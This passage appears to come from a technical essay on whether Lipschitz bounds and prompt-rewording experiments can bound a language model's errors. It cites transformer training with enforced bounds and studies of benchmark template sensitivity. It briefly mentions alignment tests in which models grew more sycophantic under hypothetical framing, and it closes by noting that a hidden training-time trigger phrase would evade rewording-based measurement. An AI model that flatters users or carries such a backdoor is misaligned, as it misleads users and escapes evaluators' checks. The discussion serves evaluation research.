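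Another approach is to enforce a small Lipschitz constant during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this for models with 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). A model with a constant of at most 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

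Newhouse and colleagues suspect that this bound is loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model was far from the worst case the bound allows. But a proof about untested prompts has to use the bound, and with L = 10²⁶⁴ no realistic sample has a small enough fill distance.

Even L = 10 would be too large to give a useful bound for most changes of wording. Newhouse and colleagues limited the size of each token's vector to 1, and replacing a token with an unrelated one can change its vector by about 1. The Lipschitz bound then allows the output to change by about 10. So the bound is more useful for tiny numerical disturbances than for edits a person could make.

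A much tighter bound on the model's outputs could give a useful bound on its error. Suppose the logits for two prompts differ by at most 0.001 after any partial answer. The probability of each next token then differs between the prompts by a factor of at most e^0.002, and the probability of a 200-token answer by a factor of at most e^0.4, or about 1.5. If the same answers count as failures for both prompts, a failure rate of 1% on one implies at most 1.5% on the other. This relies on the model sampling its answers at random. If it always chose the most likely token, an arbitrarily small change in the logits could change its answer.

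### Does rewording a question change the result?

Since we can't prove an answer from the architecture, we have to look at experiments. Early studies, including one by Sclar and colleagues in 2023, found that language models were sensitive to details as small as an added punctuation mark. In one comparison, labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

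Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They ran seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Traditional scoring of multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. For open questions, it uses fixed rules to extract an answer and compare it with the reference. Both methods can mark a correct answer as wrong if the model expresses it in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues compared these scores with those from a language model that judged whether each answer had the right meaning.

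Under traditional scoring, Gemma-2, a model with nine billion parameters, had an accuracy on ARC-Challenge of between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rules recognise equivalent expressions, which supports the explanation that rigid scoring caused the variation.

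These results concern average accuracy. In the same study, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The result was the same under every template for only 73% of the questions. The share was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues regard this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the other 27% are a serious problem for a bound on individual errors. The models always chose the most likely token, so the error on each of those questions was 0 with one wording and 1 with another. If different wordings of a question count as the same prompt, no Lipschitz constant is large enough to allow for that difference.

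Both findings can be true because changes on different questions cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the checked questions changed between templates. Suppose that for 140 of 1,000 questions, an independent coin toss for each template decided whether the model answered correctly. The average accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured. Rewording would change which questions the model fails but hardly change how many. A hospital interested in the overall average could therefore ignore the wording, even though it could determine whether a patient with one question gets a correct answer.

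*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the task of predicting which rewordings of a prompt will cause errors, and provides PromptSET, a dataset of slightly modified prompts. The paper says that language models can generate variations of a prompt but can't judge which will be most effective. Even a good measure of how similar two prompts are in meaning may therefore poorly predict how similar their errors are.

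The evidence is less consistent for alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception or flattery. In a small 2026 experiment, 14 models answered seven base prompts about honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, along with 26 kinds of rewording. The effects of rewording varied between models and tests. One of the few consistent results was that models became more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical. However, each model answered each rewording only four times, which gives a yes-or-no score a standard error of up to 25 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the inconsistency.

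Rewording a prompt can also make a rare error far more likely while barely changing e(x). The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried, for example, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An increase from one in a million to one in a thousand raises e(x) by only about 0.001, which is very smooth by the Lipschitz definition. But a model that answers a million questions a day would go from about one harmful answer a day to about a thousand.

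### Measuring smoothness on average

Although evaluators can't confirm a Lipschitz constant, they can measure how much the error changes on average when they reword a prompt. The following calculation uses only standard tools, but it does not appear to be a published evaluation method. Fix a procedure for rewording, draw prompts x from μ, and let x′ be the reworded version of x. Ask each version twice. If y₁ and y₂ are the observed errors for x, and y₁′ and y₂′ are those for x′, then the product

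(y₁ − y₁′)(y₂ − y₂′)

averages (e(x) − e(x′))², provided the answers are independent, for the same reason as in the earlier estimates of the mean square error.

Let s be the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average of (e(x) − e(x′))². By the same argument as in the earlier bound for slices, rewording every prompt in a slice of mass α changes the slice's mean error by at most

s/√α.

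In the coin-toss version of the ARC-Challenge results, two templates disagree on 7% of the questions, so s is √0.07, or about 0.26. For a slice with a mass of 25%, the limit is 0.53. This limit is much larger than the change in overall accuracy because it also covers a slice made up of exactly the questions that got worse.

The measurement applies only to the rewordings the procedure produces. Someone with access to a model's training can build in a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever a prompt contains it. Adding the phrase may change a prompt by only a few words, but s can still be zero if the procedure never inserts it.
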